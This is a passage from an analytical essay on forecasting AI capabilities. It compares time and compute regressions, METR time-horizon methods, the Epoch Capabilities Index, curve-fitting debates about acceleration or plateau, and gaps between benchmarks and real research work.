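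The match is imperfect because Opus 4.5 ran at a high reasoning setting, which let it do a lot of work before each action. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that ignoring compute at answer time might make their forecasts too conservative. For the simple set-up, they forecast 54% in January 2026 and 90% in January 2028. Interpolating between these gives about 77% in January 2027, so progress ran roughly a year ahead of the forecast.

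The forecasts put elaborate set-ups 33 points ahead of simple ones, but the actual gap was about four. Elaborate set-ups had scored higher because they handled planning, testing and retrying for the model. Developers have since trained models to do much of this themselves, which probably explains why the forecast was too low for simple set-ups and too high for elaborate ones. Both forecasts assumed that the relationship between each set-up's score and general capability would stay the same.

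The RE-Bench forecast and the Cybench forecast for the best set-up were both too low. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems, but the forecast would have been too low even if the model had scored zero on the other two, because the average would still be 0.81. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast expert-level performance on RE-Bench for about December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That performance came about a year early, near the start of the interval.

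Even so, the date trend was much better over a year than assuming no progress, an advantage the backtest's windows were too short to show. The best Cybench score was 35% around the end of 2024, so a forecast of no change would have missed by 47 points, compared with 16 for the trend. On SWE-bench Verified in the simple set-up, the best score in the data was 34%, and a forecast of no change would have missed by 43 points, compared with 23 for the trend.

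Human forecasters did about as well as the formula on two benchmarks and far better on the third. In a survey of 421 forecasters, the median prediction for the end of 2025 was 88% on SWE-bench Verified, 62% on Cybench and 1.1 on RE-Bench. Epoch AI reports that those who gave high forecasts for RE-Bench tended to think its problems suited reasoning models and that developers would optimise for those problems. Fitting a line to past ratings leaves out such judgements. Many of the forecasters had also seen early results for o3, which were not in the data that Pimpale and colleagues used.

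SWE-bench Verified is a flawed measure. Epoch AI cites analyses suggesting that 5 to 10% of its problems contain errors. In Epoch's tests, only 87% of the problems had been solved by any model, so to match the forecast of 87%, one model would have had to solve all of those. Laboratories have also left out problems that would not run properly. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems. Leaving out 23 problems can change a score by several points, so the six-point miss for the best set-up means little.

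Scores in the simple set-up soon passed even the forecast for the best set-up. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) put Claude Opus 5 at 97% in the simple set-up. If 5 to 10% of the benchmark's problems are faulty, a score that high probably means that models can still pass many of the faulty ones or saw the published solutions in training. In either case, the last few points are weak evidence of programming ability.

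None of these results compare forecasts from date with forecasts from compute, because Pimpale and colleagues published none from compute. A forecast from pretraining compute alone would probably have been worse than one from date. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates, with extremely wide uncertainty, that no leading company trained a model in 2025 that was substantially larger than GPT-4.5, which came out that February. If that is right, a forecaster who knew the compute of every training run in 2025 would have predicted little progress beyond GPT-4.5, but scores rose a great deal that year.

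### Starting a forecast just before reasoning models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests a time regression by extending the trend in its capability scores from the start of September 2024 and comparing the line with scores from the following year. The paper calls this starting date, just before OpenAI released o1, "maximally pessimistic". Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so the forecast period included a change in method that none of the earlier records reflected.

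The paper reports that the line slightly underestimated progress, but its other figures suggest that the miss may have been larger. The best model in its table before the cutoff, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024, has a score of 1.81. The paper estimates that capability had been growing by about 0.35 units a year before the spring of 2024. At that rate, the best model would have reached about 2.2 by August 2025, when GPT-5 came out with a score of 2.65. On a benchmark where GPT-5 scores 50% and the sigmoid slope is 2, a model at 2.2 would score about 29%. This is only a rough check, because the fitted line need not pass through Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

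Someone forecasting in September 2024 would also have had less data. If the capability scores come from the paper's full data set, they draw on tests run after that date, including tests of older models. That could make the earlier trend look smoother than it did at the time.

A forecast based on compute alone would have missed the jump too. The paper estimates from three families of Llama models that multiplying compute by five adds about 0.27 units of capability. At that rate, a year of fivefold growth in compute would have raised the best model's capability only to about 2.1. A forecaster could have added a rate of algorithmic progress, but a rate estimated before September 2024 would not have included the gains from reasoning models.

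### Tests of compute without date

Earlier work had tested only whether compute predicts benchmark scores. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen fitted scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, to training compute. According to Pimpale and colleagues, he could predict overall performance but not performance on individual tasks.

Averaging explains much of the difference. If forecasts for 25 tasks each typically miss by 15 points, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the forecast of the average typically misses by 3 points. The benefit is smaller when the errors share a cause, such as a better training method that raises scores on every task. A regulator worried about one dangerous skill cannot rely on errors canceling and should expect a larger error than past forecasts of whole benchmarks have had.

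*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a newer backtest. It uses the same six benchmarks as Pimpale and colleagues but covers thousands of models, many of them made by different people fine-tuning the same base model. It estimates the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute should stay below, rather than their average score. Zhang and colleagues fitted this ceiling to models from one period and checked it on models from the next, for four periods up to March 2025.

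On four benchmarks, the share of new models under the ceiling stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. The MATH Level 5 ceiling kept rising, and the IFEval ceiling moved somewhat in the earliest comparison. Across all six benchmarks, the average error in the share was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a ceiling estimated without compute. Compute therefore improved the estimates, but the study did not compare it with release date.

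An error of 2 points is weak evidence that the ceiling is accurate. If the share of models below the ceiling is 96% instead of the intended 98%, twice as many models as intended are above it. If the ceiling is too high, the error cannot exceed 2 points, no matter how far off the ceiling is, because the share cannot go above 100%. Most of the periods also lasted only three months, which gives methods little time to improve.

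In the same study, Zhang and colleagues fitted a second model to both parameter count and release date, and found that the ceiling for a fixed size changed greatly over longer periods. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, one of the four stable benchmarks, it rose from 15% to 52%. Parameter count is not the same as compute, since newer models of the same size often train on more text. Still, a ceiling that holds from one quarter to the next may not hold for several years.

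Larger models kept a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but small models came close to the top scores on the mathematics benchmark. Compute probably still predicts knowledge better than it predicts skills that developers can improve with new training methods.

### Why nobody has repeated the comparison

No study from 2026 appears to test whether release date or training compute better predicts the capability of newer frontier models, probably because data is missing. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compiled public records for 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Training compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon from METR. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon.

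Costa chose the systems rather than taking a complete list, so the proportions don't describe the whole field. A test on seven models would be nearly useless. Under the assumptions used earlier for 12 frontier models, cutting the sample to seven raises the standard error of the estimated return to compute from 0.23 to 0.31. An estimate of 0.49 would then have a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 1.1, which is consistent both with compute having no effect on the time horizon and with compute explaining all of its growth.

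Developers decide whether to disclose a model's compute, so the gaps in the data are not random. A comparison limited to models with known compute would consist mostly of older and open models, as the 2025 backtest did. Its result might not apply to the closed models that usually set the records.

Outsiders cannot make laboratories publish their compute, but they could measure the time horizons of open models whose compute is already known. Costa recommends testing a fixed panel of open-weight models repeatedly and setting the rules of a backtest in advance. With a panel covering several years and a wide range of model sizes, researchers could separate the effects of date and compute. They could also score forecasts made a year or two ahead, instead of two or three months.

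## How the choice of capability measure changes the trend

Even with such a panel, researchers would have to decide what to plot against date or compute. The same progress can look like a straight line on one scale and a curve on another. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that telling whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" requires a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree on a thermometer represents the same change in temperature. He thinks no such scale exists for AI capability.

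### Percentages and their ceiling

Suppose the best model scores 5% on a benchmark, and the logit of the best score then rises by one each year. The scores over the next six years are 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%, so progress seems to speed up for three years and later slow down.

Converting scores to logits straightens the curve but can't recover information that the benchmark no longer provides. On a test of 500 problems, the standard error of a 50% score is about 0.09 logits. At 97%, it is about 0.26, because only 15 failures remain to distinguish strong models. Faulty problems do more damage, because if 2% of the problems have no acceptable answer, even a perfect model scores 98%, and the trend seems to stop there.

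### How METR turns successes into hours

A time horizon has no such ceiling as long as the tests include tasks that are long enough. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculates it. Software engineers make about four timed attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid measurement of this kind and uses an expert's value instead. Each AI then attempts the tasks several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. For each AI, METR fits the curve

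ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β*·log₂ *t*

where *t* is the human time in minutes and *p* is the AI's chance of success. A higher *α* means a more capable AI, and *β* determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, and at 80% it is about 1.39, so

50% horizon = 2^(*α*/*β*)

80% horizon = 2^((*α* − 1.39)/*β*)

For example, METR's January table lists a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. With an illustrative *β* of 0.6, *α* is about 5. The curve then gives 81% success on one-hour tasks, 28% on 16-hour tasks, and an 80% horizon of about 65 minutes.

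METR fits one curve with two parameters to an AI's results across the whole range of tasks. It points out that an AI can therefore get better at very hard tasks and end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the curve, and a flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks. METR says a more flexible curve would be better.

Here is the steady progress from the earlier example again, assuming that the benchmark consists of one-hour tasks and *β* is 0.6:

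| Year | Logit of the score | Score on one-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | 1.9 minutes |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 6 minutes |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 19 minutes |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 1 hour |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 3.2 hours |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 10 hours |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 32 hours |

The logits rise in a straight line, the percentages follow an S-curve, and the horizon grows exponentially because its formula raises 2 to a power proportional to ability. The formula contains no dates, so METR's trend isn't an artefact of it. As Nguyen and Fithian note, the models could have improved at any pace, and the steady growth is an empirical finding.

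Repeated attempts by one AI at one task mostly end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, about 60% of such sets would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%. An AI with a 50% horizon of five hours therefore tends to succeed consistently on some five-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each, and trying again helps less than the formula implies. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), another reanalysis of METR's data, argues that the risk of failure within a task can be identified from repeated runs but not from time-horizon curves.

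### One scale for many benchmarks

The ECI combines benchmarks that have nothing to do with human time. It uses the model set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which each AI has a capability *C* and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*:

score = σ(*s*·(*C* − *D*))

Epoch AI estimates all of these numbers together from a large table of scores, and the models need not all have taken the same tests. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark. A later model scores 88% on it and 27% on a hard benchmark, and the newest model scores 50% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, the later model is two units above the old one and one unit below the newest. The old and newest models are therefore three units apart, even though they share no benchmark.

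The comparison in this example depends on the middle model. If its developer had trained it specially for the easy benchmark, the capability estimates for both it and the newest model would be too high. Real data usually include many linking models, which reduces this risk. The method also assumes that one number can describe an AI's capability, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at programming gets a score in between.

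The size of an ECI unit is arbitrary, because doubling every *C* and *D* while halving every slope gives the same predicted scores. Nguyen and Fithian see this as a tradeoff of combining many benchmarks, since an index that isn't tied to anything outside the tests is harder to interpret. Forecasters sometimes tie the index to METR's measure afterwards. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By this rule, the time horizon grows exponentially when the ECI rises linearly.

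### Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes

In METR's formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs had solved it, and related difficulty to human time with a flexible curve that could rise but not fall. On a logarithmic time scale, the curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a 25-minute task was not much harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

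To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, they repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Two versions of their method beat a version of METR's formula on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest AIs, the fitted curves were almost identical, so the horizons of recent frontier models barely changed.

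Nguyen and Fithian's curve shows how a forecast could go wrong, though they do not dispute the exponential trend or offer a new doubling time. Suppose an AI's ability grows by two units a year, and each doubling of task length requires one more unit, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it requires only a quarter of a unit. Going from a one-minute to a two-hour horizon then takes two years, an average doubling time of 3.5 months. But above 30 minutes, the doubling time is six months. A forecaster who extends the average for another two years would predict a horizon of about 245 hours, but the actual horizon would be 32 hours.

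METR's published trend seems to have mostly avoided this error, partly by accident. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated the AIs' abilities without converting them into minutes. When they rescaled these estimates to fit METR's chart, the two series almost matched (*R*² = 0.996). METR's formula had forced difficulty into a straight line, so the chart follows ability closely even where its labels in minutes are wrong. The risk is greater if someone replaces METR's horizons with the corrected ones and then fits a single line through them, because the corrected horizons jump as AIs pass through the flat stretch.

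Long-range forecasts have a similar problem at the other end. METR's tasks in this data set go up to about 30 hours. There is no particular reason for longer tasks to keep getting harder at the same rate, and more data on shorter tasks won't show whether they do. Going from 30 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes about two and a half doublings, or ten months at the recent pace of one doubling every four months. If each of those doublings required twice the gain in ability that earlier ones did, the same stretch would take 20 months, and if each required half the gain, it would take five.

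### Errors that move the line but not its slope

METR's calculation treats human times as exact, though they are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through to the final results in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, using code written almost entirely by AI. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The horizons themselves moved much more, and their confidence intervals widened by 14%. METR averages only successful human attempts, which probably leaves out many people who would have needed longer. Accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, up or down. At four months per doubling, that would shift the date of any milestone by almost five months.

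Errors shared by all the tasks mostly leave the slope of the trend unchanged, as Kwa and colleagues noted, but an error that grows with task length would change it. For example, METR may have used stronger engineers on the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and progress would be faster than the chart shows. If METR's times were accurate at GPT-4's level but half what they should be at Opus 4.5's, the gap between the two models would be 7.5 doublings instead of 6.5, and the doubling time would fall from 151 days to 131.

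The choice of the logistic curve seems to matter less. According to a comment on *how to game the metr plot*, many other curves fit the success rates reasonably well and give the same exponential trend.

### The top of METR's task suite

To measure an AI model well, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Timothy Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, which left little evidence of the limit of its ability. In response to excitement about the model's 12-hour horizon, David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

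Adding tasks to a suite can narrow the uncertainty in a model's estimated horizon. On METR's original suite, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the top of the interval was 11 times the bottom. On the larger suite from January 2026, the top was about four times the bottom. But METR (2026) warned in March that as models approached the limit of this suite too, the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis.

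METR's November update added a second set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes them as including much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse at tasks that require judgement than at programming. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

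The longer tasks let METR measure stronger models, but the human completion times for them are estimates, so the top of the chart now depends more on guesses about how long the work would take. The judgement tasks are harder to use in a forecast because Erdil's objection to extrapolation applies when every attempt fails. If a model produced a useful design next year, the improvement behind it might have been sudden or gradual.

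### Benchmark tasks and real work

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace human workers. He quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from ordinary ones: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies, one on video understanding and one on a broad range of paid work, which found that how long a task takes humans is a poor predictor of AI success outside software.

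METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) says that capabilities were increasing rapidly "in some sense", but that it was unclear how this corresponded to real-world impact.

Naam's version of the objection uses internal data from Google and OpenAI. He estimates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Time horizons predicted from ECI scores are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one. Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam reports estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would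 still leave a three- to fourfold gap.

Naam allows that the charts "may be narrowly correct" about performance on a benchmark. A trend can be accurate for its own measure and still be a poor proxy for something else. How much this harms a forecast of real work depends on whether the gap between the benchmark horizon and the real-work horizon is constant. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, real work would follow the benchmark's trend about 20 months late. If the gap doubles every year, the real-work horizon doubles only twice a year while the benchmark horizon doubles three times. After three years, the benchmark horizon has grown 512-fold and the real-work horizon 64-fold.

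Naam says the gap is growing quickly, and OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. If we place each group at the geometric middle of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw METR's curve through the two success rates, we get these horizons:

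| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same four percentages imply fairly fast progress at a 50% success rate and very slow progress at 80%. The 50% result is more trustworthy. In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so at that level of success the task length more than doubled in seven months. The 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. Changing October's 35% to 36% would lower the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 13 and erase its growth, which is the odd behaviour METR warned about. Naam used a fuller chart of OpenAI's results, so his 80% estimates may be more reliable than these.

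OpenAI's agents also improved on benchmarks during this period. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that scores on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By the five-point rule, that is 1.9 doublings in seven months, compared with 1.4 doublings in the 50% horizon for real tasks. The gap therefore seems to have grown by a factor of about 1.4, much less than Naam's account suggests. The report also mentions OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, the success rates understate progress, and the gap may not have grown at all.

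Success rates in these figures vary widely by type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. Suppose half of the delegated tasks are monitoring runs and half are writing code for serving systems. The average success rate is then 52%. If monitoring grows to 70% of the tasks, the average rises to 63% with no change in the agents. OpenAI could avoid this by saving one month's tasks and giving them to both older and newer models, though a saved set would eventually saturate like any other benchmark.

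Developers' own indices have the same weakness as public benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR cautioned that Anthropic's version of the ECI covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate improvement.

### What each method can measure well

A scaling law for loss avoids most of these problems. The model predicts every token in the test text, so a laboratory can measure loss over millions of tokens with very little random error, and nobody has to estimate how long a task would take a person. The shape of the trend still depends on the choice of scale, because the power law is straight on a logarithmic chart only after the forecaster subtracts the irreducible loss *E*, which is itself an estimate. The larger difficulty is relating loss to practical use. Nobody can tell from the 2.7% improvement in the Chinchilla example whether a model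 will manage a two-hour research task.

Scores tracked by date, such as time horizons, are closer to practical use but much noisier. The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. That is more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at four months per doubling.

A scaling law fitted to task scores has the same faults as the scores. In the earlier example with the flat stretch, the horizon rose 120-fold in two years. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year, a forecaster would estimate an exponent of 0.96. Above 30 minutes the true exponent is 0.56, so the scaling law overestimates future horizons just as the time regression does. Estimating the exponent only from models with horizons above 30 minutes avoids this error. Unrealistic tasks are harder to correct for, because they affect the scores whether the forecaster plots them against time or compute.

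## When progress changes speed

A time regression extends the average pace of the fitted period into the future. If the pace changed during that period, the forecast depends on when the data start.

In METR's January 2026 release, the 50% time horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is one doubling every 110 days. The table projects each rate forward from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025.

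| Period fitted | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon in November 2027 | Date of a one-month (167-hour) horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 70 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 250 hours | September 2027 |
| Recent pace in *METR Time Horizons* | 110 days | 10-fold | 530 hours | May 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1,570 hours | February 2027 |

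The highest forecast for November 2027 is 22 times the lowest, but the choice of growth rate matters much less over a few months. For Claude Opus 4.6, released 73 days after Opus 4.5, the slowest rate gives a time horizon of 6.9 hours and the fastest gives 9.4 hours. METR's estimate for that model was far too uncertain to show which rate was right.

Much of the disagreement comes from a slow stretch in 2023 and early 2024. METR estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, from May 2024, which is half a doubling in 14 months. Over the next 18 months, up to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled six times, or once every 93 days. A fit that starts in 2024 includes the fast stretch and leaves out most of the slow one. The longer record is the better basis for a forecast if more slow stretches are likely, and the shorter one is better if developers have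 found a way to keep improving models at the faster rate.

The shorter record also gives a less precise slope, because it contains fewer models and they lie closer together in time. If frontier models come out at a steady rate over *T* years, the standard error of the slope is proportional to *T*^(−3/2). A two-year record then has a standard error about six and a half times that of a seven-year record. The real difference is smaller because frontier models now come out more often. Trying several starting dates and keeping the steepest slope adds another error, because random noise affects which period looks steepest.

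### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then tested whether a forecast that allowed for a change of pace would have predicted later scores better than a single straight line.

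The study used four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the others itself, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure, where *y* is the score and *t* is time in years:

| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | *a* + *bt* | The pace never changes |
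| Reasoning split | A separate *a* + *bt* for reasoning models and for other models | Reasoning models bring a jump, a new pace or both |
| Piecewise line | A straight line that may bend once | The pace may change at a date estimated from the data |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | The pace rises, but more and more gradually |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
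| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | The pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | The pace rises by a constant percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Scores become infinite at the date *t*₀ |

The time horizon was already a logarithm, so a straight line means exponential growth in hours, and the exponential curve means something far faster.

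Epoch AI compared the curves by testing how well each predicted later data from earlier data. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and predicted the later ones. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and predicting again, until it reached the end of the data. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their RMSE over the six months after each cutoff.

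More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI repeated the test with the data prepared in four ways. One used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score available on each day, so a month with many releases got no extra weight. The broad conclusions held in all four versions, and also when Epoch AI dropped a single model or a tenth of the daily data to see whether a different curve would come first.

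Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores, and their trend then rose two to three times as fast as that of other models. A single straight line did best on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a setup developers have not trained for much. But the data included only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

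Epoch AI does not claim that reasoning itself caused the speed-up. Developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more compute at answer time within the same few months. All three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Progress on work that is hard to check may not have sped up as much.

Several other curves with a rising pace predicted nearly as well as the reasoning split. This is unsurprising, because such curves barely differ over six months. Suppose the time horizon is doubling three times a year. A straight line on the log scale gives 1.5 doublings over the next six months. A quadratic whose pace increases each year by one doubling per year gives 1.6, and a hyperbola that becomes infinite in four years gives 1.7. METR's measurements are far too noisy to tell these apart. After three years, the forecasts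 are 9, 13.5 and 36 doublings. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but not good evidence for using any particular curve to forecast several years ahead.

### Why nobody could have fitted the split in time

A forecaster in August 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a trend line to, because OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, that September. With only two or three models, a forecaster can draw a line but can't estimate how far off it might be.

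In Epoch AI's later estimates of ECI scores, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3 in May 2024, which was still the record that August. A line through these two scores rises by 5.4 points a year and reaches 140 in mid-November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that month, so a forecast made from that line before the change would have been 14 points too low.

Suppose another forecaster recognised in December 2024 that reasoning models needed a separate trend line. The September models scored 135.2 (o1-preview) and 136.4 (o1-mini), and o1, released 96 days later, scored 142.3. A line from o1-preview to o1 rises by 27 points a year and reaches 167 by the same date in November 2025. This forecast is 13 points too high, even though the forecaster identified the right change. By Naam's rule of thumb, five ECI points equal one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so each forecast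 was off by more than two and a half doublings.

Epoch AI's test removes only some of this hindsight. Every prediction used scores from before its cutoff, but Epoch AI chose to separate reasoning models after seeing how much they had improved. In 2023 a forecaster could just as easily have separated models that accept images or models that can read very long documents. Each extra trend line would have needed its own data, and most would probably have made the forecasts worse.

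Neither the curves with a gradually rising pace nor the piecewise line requires anyone to know which models matter, but the piecewise line can give a misleading date for the change. Because the line has to be continuous, it can fit a sudden jump only by starting to climb beforehand. This may be why Epoch AI's earlier analysis dated the ECI speed-up to April 2024, five months before o1-preview.

### The case that growth is about to flatten

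Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the same record fits a curve that is about to level off. They took METR's estimates for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted

*h* = *γ*·σ(*δ*₁*d* + *δ*₂)

Here *h* is the time horizon in minutes, *d* is the release date and σ is the sigmoid function. The horizon grows almost exponentially at first, then almost linearly, and finally levels off at *γ*. Growth in minutes per year is fastest at the inflection point, where the horizon is half of *γ*. METR had placed that point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues' fit puts it on 6 June 2025.

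The sigmoid missed METR's estimates by about 5 minutes on average (root mean square), while METR's exponential missed by about 18. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison unfairly favours their sigmoid, because they minimised errors in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon.

Measuring errors in minutes also gives nearly all the influence to recent models. A curve that is 50% too high misses GPT-4's 4-minute horizon by 2 minutes, but misses a 160-minute horizon by 80 minutes. Squaring the errors makes the larger miss count 1,600 times as much. The fit therefore depends mostly on whether a few noisy estimates from 2025 happened to bend downwards.

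Later models have gone past this curve. Its ceiling must be about twice the horizon at the inflection point. OpenAI released o3, whose horizon was a little under two hours, seven weeks before that point, so the ceiling is probably around four hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the data, and METR estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the same set of tasks, though with a wide interval. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and the bottom of its interval was above five hours.

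Ge and colleagues also propose a more elaborate model, which is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two technologies:

*h* = *γ*₁·*b*·(1 + *γ*₂·*r*)

The base ability *b* comes mainly from larger models and more data. The reasoning ability *r* is zero for models without reasoning. Each follows its own sigmoid over time, with fitted inflection points at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. In this account, growth looked exponential because reasoning took off as pretraining was slowing down, and it will stop unless there is another breakthrough.

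The paper proves a simplified version of the claim by multiplying several sigmoids, one for each technology, with evenly spaced inflection points. Each sigmoid grows exponentially at first, and because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, their growth rates add. With three technologies, the growth rate starts at three units, falls to two when the first technology levels off, then to one, and finally to almost zero. If all the technologies exist from the start, growth only slows. Progress in METR's record sped up in 2024, so at least one important technology must have arrived late. The mathematics can't be used to predict whether another will arrive.

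This model's forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's chart ended in May with Claude Mythos, so the data stop just before the two forecasts diverge. A rough calculation still gives some reason to doubt the model. Doubling every seven months from o3 gives a time horizon of about 7 hours in June 2026. In the model, reasoning is then at half its maximum, so it can add at most one more doubling, to about 15 hours, plus any growth left in base ability. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more that spring, though it considers figures that high unreliable.

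Most evidence from after July comes from other measures, and none of it looks like a plateau. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still described capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly. The best evidence that progress has sped up again comes from inside Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks that METR staff spent at the company, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They studied benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

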